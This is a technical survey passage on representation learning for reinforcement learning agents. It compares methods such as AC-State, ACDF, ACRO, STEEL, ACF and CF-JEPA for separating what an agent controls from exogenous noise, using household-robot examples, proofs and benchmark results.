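### Environments that keep time

When all the loops do share a common factor, the witness distance can be infinite, as it is for the six-state ring from the previous section. Each step takes the agent from an odd-numbered state to an even-numbered one or back, so it cannot reach both s₁ and s₄ in the same number of steps from any starting point. If the agent moves at random, an encoder that merges opposite states loses no accuracy in predicting actions at any horizon. Its outputs show how far around the ring the agent has moved, except for a possible extra half turn,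 and whether k is odd or even determines whether to add that half turn. AC-State can therefore wrongly merge opposite states on the ring, as a one-step model can.

Levine and colleagues give the example of a track shaped like a figure of eight. At the junction a, one action sends the agent round a loop through b and c, and the other sends it round a loop through d and e. Both loops take three steps. AC-State merges b with c and d with e, whatever the horizon. On the resulting map, an agent in the merged state b/c sometimes moves to a and sometimes stays put, and the map can't be used to predict which.

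That unpredictability offers a way to detect the mistake. Levine and colleagues add a forward loss,

L_fwd = −log g(φ(o_{t+1}) | φ(o_t), a_t),

where g predicts the next code from the present one and the action. This loss is zero only if the transitions between codes are deterministic, so merging b with c raises it. They named the combined method ACDF. They proved that if K is at least as large as the largest finite witness distance, every encoder that minimizes the two losses together gives a correct endogenous state.

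The merged ring still scores zero on the forward loss, and it counts as correct under Levine and colleagues' definition. Whether the agent is on an odd or even state alternates at every step regardless of what it does, so the definition treats this information as exogenous. An agent with these features would need a clock to know whether it had reached the dock or the place opposite.

More than one encoder can also be correct. Suppose a robot can switch a lamp or leave it alone, and an unrelated light blinks on at every other step. One encoder outputs whether the lamp is on. Another outputs whether the lamp and the blinking light match, which is equally predictable from its own last value and the robot's action. This is a version of a two-state example in Levine and colleagues' paper. A planner could use either encoder, but someone reading the second one's output would have trouble working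 out what the robot controls.

### How much the repair helps

Levine and colleagues first compared the two methods in environments with ten possible observations, few enough that they could try every possible encoder. They ran each test 50 times. In the periodic environment, AC-State never found a correct encoder, whereas ACDF with a horizon of two found one in every run once it had 200 steps of data. In an environment where the witness distance exceeds the diameter, AC-State failed at every horizon up to six and succeeded at seven, while ACDF succeeded at every horizon, including one.

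Long horizons also need more data. In the hardest of these environments, with 16,000 steps of data, AC-State succeeded in 98 per cent of runs at K = 22 but in only 38 per cent at K = 28. ACDF reached 100 per cent at K = 16.

The researchers then trained neural networks on images, using both AC-State and ACDF. A run counted as a success if plans made with the features reached at least 98 per cent of 1,000 goals. On the nine-maze task, both methods succeeded in all 20 runs. On a periodic track with 40 positions, AC-State succeeded in one run of 20 and ACDF in 19.

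The settings that worked on the track don't match the theory very well. The track's largest witness distance is 10, but in the preliminary runs ACDF failed every time with a horizon of 5 or 10 and succeeded every time with a horizon of 1, as long as it had at least 80 codes. The version that worked therefore combined a one-step inverse loss with a forward loss, much as Ivashkov and colleagues later did without the list of codes. The proof concerns encoders that minimize the loss exactly, so it provides little information about which horizon makes the loss easiest to minimize.

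Levine and colleagues call AC-State's failures edge cases because they disappear if at least one endogenous state can lead to itself. An agent can wait there to make two paths equally long, so the witness distance never exceeds D. The robot arm had such states because a blocked move left it where it was. The household robot has them too, whenever it does nothing in a room where nothing it affects is changing.

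### Boxes, and logs that someone else collected

*Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) applied the first-action loss to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from an existing log without trying actions itself. The paper's method, ACRO, outputs continuous numbers instead of a code from a list, and it has no bottleneck. It therefore isn't restricted to a small number of states, but it also lacks the part of AC-State that forces out irrelevant detail. In the paper's experiments, the features still excluded irrelevant details, including background videos that changed between episodes and eight other agents on the screen. Agents trained on these features outperformed agents trained on the alternatives.

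Islam and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to remove exogenous detail. Many offline algorithms estimate the long-run value of each action by repeatedly updating it from the estimated value of the next state. The usual convergence proofs require that the features can represent the result of every update. Islam and colleagues proved that the endogenous state meets this requirement, but that adding exogenous detail to it can violate the requirement, in which case those proofs no longer apply.

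They also tested whether the features include an object that the agent moves, which matters more for finding out what an agent affects. Suppose the household robot stands just to the left of the box. If it steps right and then left, it pushes the box and returns to where it started. If it steps left and then right, it also returns, but the box hasn't moved. After two steps, the robot's first action can be inferred from the box's position but not from the robot's. Training on two-step prediction therefore encourages the encoder to represent the box, while one-step prediction doesn't.

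Islam and colleagues trained ACRO on 500,000 samples from each of two grid worlds, one where the agent pushes a block and one where it pulls it. In both, the features captured the positions of the agent and the block and left out the exogenous noise. In the pushing world, the researchers made a block that went off one edge reappear at the opposite edge so that it couldn't get stuck in a corner, as a box would in an ordinary room if the robot could only push.

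### A vase stays broken

A box stuck in a corner and a broken vase both violate the bounded-diameter assumption. If the robot knocks a vase off a shelf, no sequence of its seven actions will restore it, so the states with the vase whole are no longer reachable. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes unsafe environments and irreversible changes, such as a robot getting permanently stuck or damaged. Irreversible changes matter most to someone who wants to limit side effects.

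The assumption matters in practice as well as in the proof. Suppose the robot collects one log of 14,000 steps and breaks the vase once, and that AC-State compares observations up to ten steps apart. Of the roughly 140,000 pairs to learn from, only 55, or 0.04 per cent, have the vase whole at the start and broken at the end. These pairs barely affect the average loss, but representing the vase could nearly double the number of codes, since each position of the robot would need one for the vase whole and one for the vase broken. A bottleneck would probably discard whether the vase is broken, even though the robot controls whether it breaks. More data from the same run would make the problem worse, because the share of the log in which the vase is whole shrinks towards zero.

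The requirement that transitions be deterministic excludes other things an owner might care about. A vase may or may not break when it falls, and a cat may run from the robot in any direction. Because the robot affects both, they belong to the endogenous state, which the theory requires to change deterministically. The guarantee doesn't hold in such environments, but Lamb and colleagues say that AC-State can still be run in them, since only part of the proof needs determinism.

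Assuming a finite number of states is also restrictive, even for a digital robot that moves in whole paces. In a room with 100 floor positions, the robot and one box can be arranged in 9,900 ways. Adding a button, a lamp and a tap, each with two settings, brings the total to 79,200 states. A second box raises it to about 7.8 million. In slides on *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine and colleagues note that existing algorithms assume the agent visits every possible endogenous state often during training. They list learning from states made of many separate parts as an open problem.

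### What other algorithms relax

Efroni and colleagues' original algorithm, PPE, doesn't require the agent to be able to undo its actions, because the endogenous state returns to nearly the same starting point after each fixed-length episode. Since transitions are almost deterministic, repeating a sequence of actions from the start produces new observations of the same endogenous state, with different exogenous noise each time. The number of samples PPE needs grows with the number of endogenous states and doesn't depend on the number of exogenous ones. Resetting the environment is easy in a simulator, but with a physical robot someone has to do it. For example, PPE could learn about a robot breaking a vase in every episode if someone put an identical vase back before the next one.

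A second algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, ExoRL, allows random endogenous transitions and random starting states, but it assumes that the observation is already divided into separate variables and only identifies which of them the actions affect. For a robot with a camera, finding those variables is most of the problem. A 2024 method by Zakaria Mhammedi and colleagues handles random transitions without such a division, but it needs a simulator that can return to any observation the agent has seen.

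Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory*, removed the need for resets. Their algorithm, STEEL, repeats a sequence of actions. Because the endogenous transitions are deterministic, this eventually puts the agent in a cycle, and each pass through the cycle gives new observations of the same states. STEEL can wait long enough between samples for the exogenous state to become nearly independent of its earlier values. It is the first method with a proven upper limit on how much data it needs when learning from one unbroken run. It also drops the assumption that each observation identifies e, so the robot could have a switch that hides the television picture without affecting the broadcast. So far the researchers have tested it on two toy problems.

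| Algorithm | Needs resets | Needs every endogenous state reachable from every other | Allows random endogenous transitions | Proven limit on the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | yes | no | barely | yes |
| ExoRL | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AC-State | no | yes | no | no |
| ACDF | no | yes | no | no |
| STEEL | no | yes | no | yes |

More recent work relaxes different assumptions. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) does not need recorded actions but still assumes deterministic transitions, episodes of fixed length and a single starting state. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) allows random endogenous transitions in its definition of the exogenous block MDP, and uses this framework to analyse how models infer actions from video.

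None of the five algorithms in the table has a guarantee for a robot that runs continuously without resets and can do something it cannot undo. Some allow damage that the robot cannot repair within an episode, but they rely on a reset to repair it. Those that work without resets assume that the robot can always repair any damage itself.

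## Factors that can be controlled separately

The multi-step methods recover the endogenous state as a whole. AC-State, for instance, gives every arrangement of the room its own code, and the codes do not show when two arrangements differ only in the lamp. A more ambitious aim is to find the separate parts of what an agent controls, such as the box, the lamp and the tap, and give each its own feature. An owner could read such features more easily, and a learner would have less to learn. The room with one box has 79,200 states, but its five parts have only 206 possible values in total (100 + 100 + 2 + 2 + 2).

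### A feature paired with a policy

In *Independently Controllable Features* (2017), Bengio, Thomas and colleagues call a factor independently controllable if some policy changes that factor and not the others. They therefore learn features in pairs with policies. Policy π_k should change feature f_k and leave the other features alone, and they measure how well an action does this by its selectivity:

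sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σ_j |f_j(s′) − f_j(s)| ].

The numerator is the change in f_k, and the denominator is the total change in all the features. Selectivity is one if the action changes f_k alone, and a half if it changes f_k and one other feature equally. The features come from an autoencoder, and training minimizes

reconstruction error − λ Σ_k E[ log sel(s, a, k) ],

where π_k chooses the action a and λ sets how much selectivity counts. The same training adjusts the encoder and the policies, so each feature and its policy shape each other.

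Reconstruction error alone can't separate the factors. Suppose a square moves around a grid with coordinates x and y. The decoder can redraw the image equally well whether the encoder outputs x and y or x + y and x − y. But a step to the right changes both x + y and x − y by one, so each has a selectivity of a half, whereas x has a selectivity of one.

Bengio and colleagues tested this with a small square that four actions moved up, down, left or right. Two of the four learned features tracked the square's horizontal position and two tracked its vertical position, one for each direction of movement. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the images but learned no such features. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a longer follow-up, found that the method still worked when the environment ignored or randomized up to half of the actions. In another test, eight actions moved two handwritten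 digits around a grid. Training for selectivity alone, with no reconstruction loss, was enough to recover all four coordinates, but it was slower.

A fixed list of features assumes a fixed set of objects. If a room sometimes has one box and sometimes three, it is unclear which box "feature 5" refers to. Bengio and colleagues connect this to the binding problem in neuroscience, which asks how a brain represents a red circle and a blue square without confusing them with a red square and a blue circle. The follow-up paper replaced the numbered list with a continuous description of each factor, but acknowledged that the problem remained.

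Thomas, Bengio and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, gave selectivity a firmer basis. They had a network propose a change φ, ran a policy meant to produce it, and took the ratio of how well φ matched the result to how well other proposals matched it. The average logarithm of this ratio is a lower bound on the mutual information between φ and the resulting latent state. They also extended the policies to three steps. But they reported that training was unstable and that the network often stopped proposing some of the possible changes.

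### Obstacles that disappear

Little in these experiments moved by itself. Sawada (2018), in *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, added objects that moved at random and found that Thomas and colleagues' model reconstructed the controllable object but omitted the others, while an ordinary autoencoder reconstructed both.

The selectivity formula rewards the encoder for leaving out obstacles that move on their own. If an obstacle moves one unit at every step and has its own feature, its movement adds to the denominator. An action that moves the agent one unit then has a selectivity of a half, and the encoder can raise it to one by dropping the obstacle. The reconstruction error penalizes this, but in Sawada's tests the penalty was too weak to prevent it. If the dropped obstacle can block the agent, the features are missing part of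 the endogenous state.

Sawada's remedy was to add a second autoencoder for the obstacles and sum the two outputs to form the image. When both networks were trained from scratch, objects sometimes ended up in the wrong network, because nothing in the training specified which network should represent which objects. Sawada fixed this by training the first network alone with the selectivity objective, so that it had already learned to ignore obstacles when joint training began.

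### Dividing out what would have happened anyway

Selectivity counts every change between two images, whatever caused it. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) instead compare what follows an action with what follows a no-op, using a method they call Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF).

They assume that the state consists of factors s₁, …, s_K, and that an action a affects only some of them. The others evolve exactly as they would under the no-op, a₀. The agent sees an image x, which a smooth, invertible function produces from the state. The probability density of the next image is then

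T(x′ | x, a) = V(x′) · T(s₁′ | s, a) · … · T(s_K′ | s, a).

V(x′) converts a density over states into a density over images. It depends on how the rendering function stretches space near x′, but not on the action. Now divide by the same expression for the no-op:

T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀) = [V(x′) ∏ T(s_i′ | s, a)] / [V(x′) ∏ T(s_i′ | s, a₀)].

V(x′) cancels. So does the term for every factor that the action leaves alone, because that term is the same above and below the line. If the action affects only s_j, what remains is

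T(s_j′ | s, a) / T(s_j′ | s, a₀).

Given the present state, the ratio depends on the next value of s_j and nothing else.

For example, suppose the robot is at the button and the television picture has a 30 per cent chance of being bright at the next step. The button is down with probability 0.98 after a press and 0.01 after a no-op. The probability of a bright picture with the button down is therefore 0.294 after a press and 0.003 after a no-op, a ratio of 98. For a dark picture with the button down, the probabilities are 0.686 and 0.007, and the ratio is again 98. The ratio doesn't depend on the television picture, even though nobody labelled the television as a distractor.

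In practice the agent doesn't know these probabilities. ACF gives each learned feature a small network that scores the feature's possible next values under each action, then adds the scores across features. The total for action a minus the total for the no-op estimates the logarithm of the ratio. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues train these differences as classifiers that recognize each action's transitions, correcting for how often the behaviour policy chose each action. They also use a one-step inverse loss and a forward loss, which trains the scores to distinguish the true next state from others.

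### When the factors are identifiable

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues proved that each learned feature corresponds to exactly one true factor if these conditions hold:

- The encoder and the function that produces the images are smooth and invertible, and the set of possible states is connected, meaning that it forms a single piece.
- For every factor, some action changes it in a way that differs from its natural evolution.
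- The learned scores match the true transition probabilities.
- Each action's scores differ from the no-op's in at most one learned feature.

The learned features may be in any order and on any scale. For example, one feature could be the cube of the box's position, but it could not combine information about the box and the lamp.

The proof is based on how the log-ratio for an action responds to small changes in the next state. It responds to only one true factor and, by the last condition, to only one learned feature. By the chain rule, this is possible only if that feature varies with that factor and no other. Repeating the argument for an action on each factor pairs every factor with a learned feature. The pairing is the same in every state, because a feature could change factors only if it stopped responding to its old one, which continuity and invertibility rule out.

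The last condition is the weak point, because it describes the outcome of training. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that their classifiers make it more likely to hold, since each competes to capture what is distinctive about its action. The states in their three benchmarks also don't strictly form a connected set, because the benchmarks are grids of separate cells.

### A taxi, four rooms and a locked door

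They tested ACF on small images from three simple games, using 150,000 transitions for each. To score a method, they trained a probe to predict each true variable from each learned feature, then matched features to variables as favourably as possible. A perfect method would explain all the variance in each matched variable and none in the others. The comparison methods were:

- GCL, a general contrastive method for separating factors
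- DMS, which looks for a sparse graph of what affects what
- MSA, which combines forward and inverse losses without trying to separate factors

ACF separated the factors better than the other three methods in every game. In *Taxi*, a taxi carries a passenger around a grid. The passenger can't move without the taxi, so their positions are correlated and even an ideal method would not get a perfect score. In *FourRooms*, the agent can turn, so whether "forward" changes its horizontal or vertical position depends on which way it faces. DMS had trouble here because, unlike ACF, it assumes that an action affects the same factors in every state.

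*DoorKey*, in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door, was the hardest. ACF's features explained on average 57 per cent of the variance in their matched variables, and the best unmatched feature explained 25 per cent. Part of the shortfall is by design, because the average includes the door's vertical position, which the agent can't change. ACF didn't identify this variable, while DMS partly did. But 57 per cent is far from a clean separation. The ratio loss contributed less than the derivation might suggest. Removing it lowered the matched score to 51 per cent, a smaller drop than the variation between training runs, while removing the forward loss lowered the score to 20 per cent.

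### Splitting the latent state in two

A less ambitious approach is to divide the latent state into a controllable part and an uncontrollable part, without separating the factors inside each. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, combined this division with a second one, between information that is relevant to the reward and information that isn't. They consider information useful only if it is both controllable and relevant to the reward. In one of their tests, the signal part of their model held only the robot and its target, while an earlier method called TIA put the background in its signal part and the robot's position in its noise part. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), however, described the performance of Denoised MDPs with distractors as moderate and more variable.

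A driver can't control other cars but needs to predict them. *Iso-Dream* (2022) therefore models both controllable and uncontrollable changes, with an inverse loss that encourages the model to put them in separate branches. To estimate how good a situation is, the agent predicts future states of the uncontrollable branch and combines them with the present controllable state.

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) reports a small experiment in an environment with features of all four types. An objective based on controllability alone dropped both uncontrollable features, including the one the task required. It didn't reliably keep the controllable ones either. Probes for these averaged 0.67, where guessing would give about 0.5, but only because one run scored 1.00 while the others stayed near chance. An objective based on reward kept the two relevant features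 and dropped the rest.

### CF-JEPA

In October 2026 the two-way split reappeared in a model that uses neither rewards nor image reconstruction. Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, started from LeWM, the Gaussian model that served as the main comparison for sensorimotor world models. They divided the encoder's 192 output numbers into a controllable part z^c, with 128 numbers, and an uncontrollable part z^u, with 64. The training objective has four terms:

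L = L_fwd + α L_inv + β L_adv + γ L_Gauss.

The forward loss uses two separate predictors. One predicts the next z^c from the current z^c and the action, and the other predicts the next z^u from the current z^u alone. The inverse loss trains the encoder to make the action recoverable from z^c. The adversarial loss trains a second inverse model to predict the action from z^u, but the gradient changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. The last term is the Gaussian term that LeWM already used to prevent collapse. The agent plans using only z^c.

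Byrd and colleagues tested the model in clean scenes and in scenes where two coloured rectangles slid along the edges of the image. The table gives the success rates as percentages. The clean results for the two comparison models come from those models' own papers.

| Task | LeWM, clean | Sensorimotor, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWM, distractors | Sensorimotor, distractors | CF-JEPA, distractors |
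|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 86 | 66 | 61 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| Pushing a block | 96 | 83 | 78 | 1 | 86 | 87 |
| Moving a cube | 74 | 84 | 81 | 42 | 84 | 85 |
| Two rooms | 87 | 99 | 95 | 33 | 98 | 95 |

In clean scenes, CF-JEPA scored 25 percentage points below LeWM on the arm task and 18 below on block-pushing. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the inverse loss caused this, because the sensorimotor model also trailed LeWM on these tasks. With two distractors, LeWM did badly on all four tasks, but the inverse loss alone was enough to protect against them on three. The split made a large difference only for the arm, which is thin and fills little of the image.

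CF-JEPA's advantage over the sensorimotor model mattered more as the scene became busier. With 64 rectangles, CF-JEPA pushed the block successfully 57 per cent of the time and the sensorimotor model 27 per cent. With 32 rectangles in the two rooms, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The cube task didn't show this pattern, but it is a poor test of perception. Its controller positions the gripper directly, so the planner needs only the goal image, and success didn't fall even when the researchers hid the whole scene. In a simulated arm task where the model did have to infer the arm's configuration from the image, with 16 rectangles present, CF-JEPA came within two centimetres of the goal 35 per cent of the time and the sensorimotor model 22 per cent.

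CF-JEPA pushed the block more successfully with distractors than without them. Byrd and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian term, which forces the encoder to fill both parts. A clean block-pushing scene contains nothing uncontrollable to put in z^u, so some information about the block ends up there, where the planner can't use it. Probes supported this explanation, with z^c explaining about 10 percentage points more of the variance in the block's position when the model had trained with distractors. The adversarial loss can leave block information in z^u because it removes only what helps to reveal the latest action, and a stationary block reveals nothing about that action. An overseer who trusted the label "uncontrollable" would therefore have been misled about the object the agent was meant to push.

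Byrd and colleagues placed the rectangles where they wouldn't cover the task, except in an extra test on the cube, where longer rectangles partly hid the robot and the cube. They also assume, as in an exogenous block MDP, that nothing uncontrollable affects the controllable part, so they would have to extend the model to handle a person working beside the robot.

### Factors that move together

If one switch turns on two lamps, a separate feature for each lamp has a selectivity of one half, while a single feature for "both lamps" has a selectivity of one. No policy can change one lamp without the other, so the lamps are a single factor under Bengio and colleagues' definition. This fairly describes what the robot controls, even if its owner thinks of the lamps as two things.

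The box is a harder case because when the robot walks into it, both move one pace, so no single action changes the box alone. Over two steps, the robot can push the box and step back, leaving only the box moved. The box is therefore independently controllable if we compare states two steps apart, but not if we compare adjacent ones. ACF makes only the one-step comparison, and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may need to know about variables it can't control in one step.

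Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, worked out which factors can remain mixed. They fit a model of the data with as few links as possible between actions and factors, assuming that the factors don't influence each other within a time step. Under further conditions on how strongly actions affect the factors, they proved that if some action affects factor i but not factor j, the feature learned for i contains nothing about j. The same four moves affect both the robot and the box, so this result doesn't guarantee that their features will be separate. They also proved results based on which factors depend on which others over time, and these may separate some pairs that the actions can't. Their experiments used synthetic data.

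### Actions that change several things

A method can separate factors even when one action affects several of them. In one maze, *Independently Controllable Factors* included an action that moved the agent down and left at once. The method learned no separate feature for this action because the features for "down" and "left" already accounted for it.

Lachapelle and colleagues' rule covers cases where no action has a single effect. Suppose a robot has three levers:

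| | Lamp | Blind | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever 1 | changes | changes | – |
| Lever 2 | – | changes | changes |
| Lever 3 | changes | – | changes |

Each lever changes two of the three devices. But for any two devices, some lever changes the first and not the second, so all three would be separable under their theorem. ACF's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that each action has only one effect.

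The learned factors also depend on which actions the agent can take. If the square on the grid could move only diagonally, a step up and to the right would change x + y and leave x − y unchanged. x + y and x − y would then score higher on selectivity than x and y, the coordinates a person would choose. So a factor that the agent learns to control separately may not be one that its owner recognizes.

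### A no-op that does something

ACF's derivation assumes that the no-op shows how the world evolves by itself. Suppose the robot carries a tray that stays level while the robot is active and tips if it does nothing. The ratio for pressing the button then contains a term for the button and another for the tray, because the tray behaves differently under the no-op. The same tray term appears in the ratios for the other five actions, so all six seem to affect the tray, even though the only action that tips it is the no-op, which is the baseline. Comparing two active actions, such as pressing the button and turning the tap, would cancel the tray term but leave terms for both the button and the tap.

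No-ops, even harmless ones, are useful only if the log contains enough of them. *IADD-TR* (2026), which also anchors its features on transitions with no action, proves that it can identify the state only where these transitions cover the situations the agent can reach. The log of a robot that is rarely idle might contain very few.

*Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the no-op as a baseline by subtracting the average prediction over all actions from the prediction for each action. Anything that is the same under every action is also in the average, so it cancels exactly. Suppose there are seven actions and the tray tips only under the no-op. If a tipped tray counts as one and a level tray as zero, the average is 1/7, so the no-op scores 6/7 and every other action scores −1/7. Most of the effect now appears under the action that causes it. But because the scores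 are relative to the average, an action that never touches the tray still gets a nonzero score for it.

The subtraction needs no retraining, and Li and colleagues applied it to models that other researchers had already trained. It revealed differences between actions that the models' ordinary predictions didn't show. It doesn't remove a distractor whose motion varies with the action, and it can't detect an effect that all the actions share. For example, if the robot's motor warms the room whichever action the robot takes, the subtraction cancels out the warmth, although the owner could prevent it by switching the robot off.

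### Total disorder

An owner may care more about a total, such as how untidy the room is, than about any one object. Untidiness depends on where everything is, so an action that moves the box changes untidiness too. A feature for untidiness would lower the selectivity of the box's feature and break ACF's condition that each action affects only one feature, so both methods discourage it. This does little harm if every object has its own feature, since the owner can calculate the total from those features.

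Scoring each part separately does more harm when an action has a reliable effect on the total but an unpredictable effect on each part. Suppose the button starts a fan that blows exactly one of 100 sheets of paper off a table, chosen at random, and the robot presses it half the time. The mutual information between the action and whether a particular sheet falls is about 0.005 bits, so a method that scores the sheets one at a time would find almost no control over any of them. The mutual information between the action and the number of sheets that fall is a full bit. ACF's model would also be wrong about the fan, because it treats the sheets as moving independently once the state and action are known, but if one sheet falls, the other 99 must stay on the table.

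## Influence that passes through other objects

A robot can press a button that starts a fan, which blows a sheet of paper off the table. Much of a household robot's influence is indirect like this, because the robot touches few things itself. An encoder trained to predict actions can leave out objects like the paper and still predict every action correctly. Some researchers therefore compare what happened with what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, and their results depend heavily on which alternative they choose.

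### What the box adds to the robot's own movement

Suppose the robot picks one of its four moves at random, on open floor with the box immediately to its right. The action A then carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Let R be the robot's displacement and B the box's. The box moves only if the robot steps right, so B by itself supplies about 0.81 bits about the action. But R is different for each of the four moves, so it supplies both bits. By the chain rule for mutual information,

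I(A; R, B) = I(A; R) + I(A; B | R) = 2 + 0.

The last term is zero because R is enough to identify the action, so B adds no information about it. A one-step inverse model can therefore reach zero loss with an encoder that omits the box.

The lamp is redundant in the same way. Even if it lit at the moment of the press, the button would also go down then, so representing the lamp would add nothing to an encoder that already represents the button. The lamp usually lights one step later, which makes it even less useful to a one-step model.

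The argument fails when the object is the only evidence of the action. If the robot's arm hides the button from the camera and the lamp lights immediately, the lamp contributes the 0.39 bits that the button contributed before. The box can also help if it blocks the camera's view of the robot, or if the wheels slip so that the robot's displacement doesn't reliably indicate its action. The pushing experiments of Islam and colleagues showed that, over two steps, the robot can return to its starting point and leave the box as the only evidence of what it did.

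The problem persists in current robotics. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) notes that a model trained to recover the action can succeed using distinguishable robot motion alone, so this kind of objective does not guarantee that the model gets the objects right. *StableIDM* (2026), an inverse model for robot arms, uses a mask centred on the robot, and without it the model overfits to the static background. If such a mask keeps only the robot's pixels, it removes the box from the training images.

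### Choosing what would have happened otherwise

Corcoll and colleagues start from the change in each pixel, e(a) = o′ − o, after the agent takes action a. The simplest test attributes a change to the agent if some other action would have produced a different change. This attributes too much, since even an idle robot counts as controlling the position of the box beside it because it could have moved the box. Comparing the action with a no-op can attribute too little. If the agent stays beside a bomb and loses health, its action is the no-op, so the difference is zero by construction and the lost health is not attributed to the agent.

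They look to human judgment for an alternative. When lightning starts a forest fire, people blame the lightning and not the oxygen, because oxygen is normally there. So they subtract what normally happens, which they define as the average over the available actions:

controlled effect of a = e(a) − average of e(ã) over all actions ã.

An explosion that occurs whatever the agent does cancels out, as it does with the subtraction that Li and colleagues use. Corcoll and colleagues say that this formula treats an unchanged health bar as normal, so that the agent is blamed for staying and gets no credit for escaping. The arithmetic gives a different result in a small example where the agent can step left, step right or stay, and only stepping right avoids the loss of one unit of health. The average change is −2/3. The table shows the full calculation, along with the case of the household robot,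 which has seven actions, standing to the left of the box.

| Action | What changes | Some other action would differ | Minus the no-op | Minus the average | Minus the most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step right into the box | box moves 1 | yes | 1 | 6/7 | 1 |
| Do nothing beside the box | box moves 0 | yes | 0 | −1/7 | 0 |
| Stay beside the bomb | health −1 | yes | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
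| Step right, away from the bomb | health 0 | yes | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

No column attributes the whole loss to staying and no effect to escaping. The most common outcome would do so if most actions led to safety, but here most don't. The average always attributes some of the loss to staying, but it also produces a small false effect on the box when the robot does nothing. Corcoll and colleagues call their own measure of normality far from ideal and suggest that it should be learned and should depend on context.

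Seitzer and colleagues considered this kind of baseline but decided against it. What would normally happen is hard to compute because it depends on the other agents in the environment, and some agents have no action that leaves the world unaffected.

### A network with two branches

An agent can't observe the outcomes of actions it didn't take, so Corcoll and colleagues trained a network to estimate the average. Their Controlled Effect Network (CEN) encodes the present image and passes the result to two branches. The "normal" branch receives only the encoded image, while the "controlled" branch also receives the action. A shared decoder turns each branch's output into a predicted change for every pixel, n and c respectively, and training minimizes

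L = MSE(c + n, e) + α · MSE(n, e),

where MSE is the mean squared error and e is the change that occurred.

The first term makes the two predictions add up to the actual change. By itself, it would let the controlled branch predict the whole change. The second term pushes the normal branch to predict as much as it can without knowing the action. Its best prediction under squared error is the average change in that situation, and the controlled branch supplies the rest. For the box, the normal branch predicts 1/7 of a pace, and the controlled branch adds 6/7 if the robot steps right. With unlimited data and perfectly flexible branches, any positive α gives this solution. In practice, larger values made the network falsely mark more pixels as controlled when the agent controlled nothing, and the researchers used 0.01.

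The average comes from the log, so it depends on how often the behaviour policy takes each action. Corcoll and colleagues say that the data should ideally come from a random policy. If the robot instead steps right nine times in ten whenever it is beside the box, the normal branch predicts 0.9 of a pace. Doing nothing then has an effect of −0.9, while pushing has a controlled effect of only 0.1, so the habitual action seems to do almost nothing.

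### Spiders, boxes and distant lamps

CEN was tested in four games, with 500,000 random transitions for training. In *Spiders*, the agent shares a small arena with a spider that moves at random. In *Clusters*, it pushes coloured boxes, and in *Lights*, it presses buttons that turn on lamps elsewhere on the screen. The fourth game was *Montezuma's Revenge*.

To check which objects a method had picked out, they used its output to mask the image of changes, then trained a probe to tell from the masked image whether each object had moved or switched. They also trained probes on CEN's controlled branch and on the features of an ordinary inverse model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections and equal one when there are none. For the spider and the skull, which the agent doesn't control, a lower score is better. The attention masks come from the attentive dynamics model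 of Choi and colleagues.

| Game and item | CEN masks | Attention masks | CEN features | Inverse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spiders*: agent | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| *Spiders*: spider | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| *Clusters*: agent | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| *Clusters*: boxes | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| *Lights*: agent | 0.97 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| *Lights*: buttons | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
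| *Lights*: lamps | 0.93 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| *Montezuma*: player | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| *Montezuma*: skull | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The attention model predicted the action correctly about 88 per cent of the time in every game, yet its masks often missed even the agent. Corcoll and colleagues suspect the cause is the model's sparse attention, which focuses on a few patches of the screen, although making it less sparse didn't help. Redundancy within a single object would produce the same result, since a few pixels of the agent can be enough to identify its action. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the attention model marks whole patches and wasn't presented as a way to outline objects.

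The redundancy argument shows that training doesn't require an encoder to keep the box or the lamp, but the encoder may keep them anyway. Here, probes of the inverse features recovered the boxes with a score of 0.77 and the lamps with 0.99. The lamp score may not mean that the encoder represented the lamps, because a lamp comes on when the agent reaches its button, and a probe could have inferred the lamp from the agent's position. Corcoll and colleagues found this kind of shortcut with the skull, which stands still only when the player dies. Once they removed those moments, the skull's score fell from 0.61 to about 0.35.

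CEN's results were uneven. In *Clusters*, its mask scores varied by about 0.4 between runs, which suggests that some runs failed badly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, its pixel-level score fell during training because, when the agent controls nothing, a single stray pixel drops the F1 score from one to zero. Most of the errors were pixels close to the right object. The researchers computed the correct answers for this game by saving and reloading it to try every action, then treating the most common outcome as normal. CEN learns an average instead, so its results would differ from those answers in some situations even if training were perfect.

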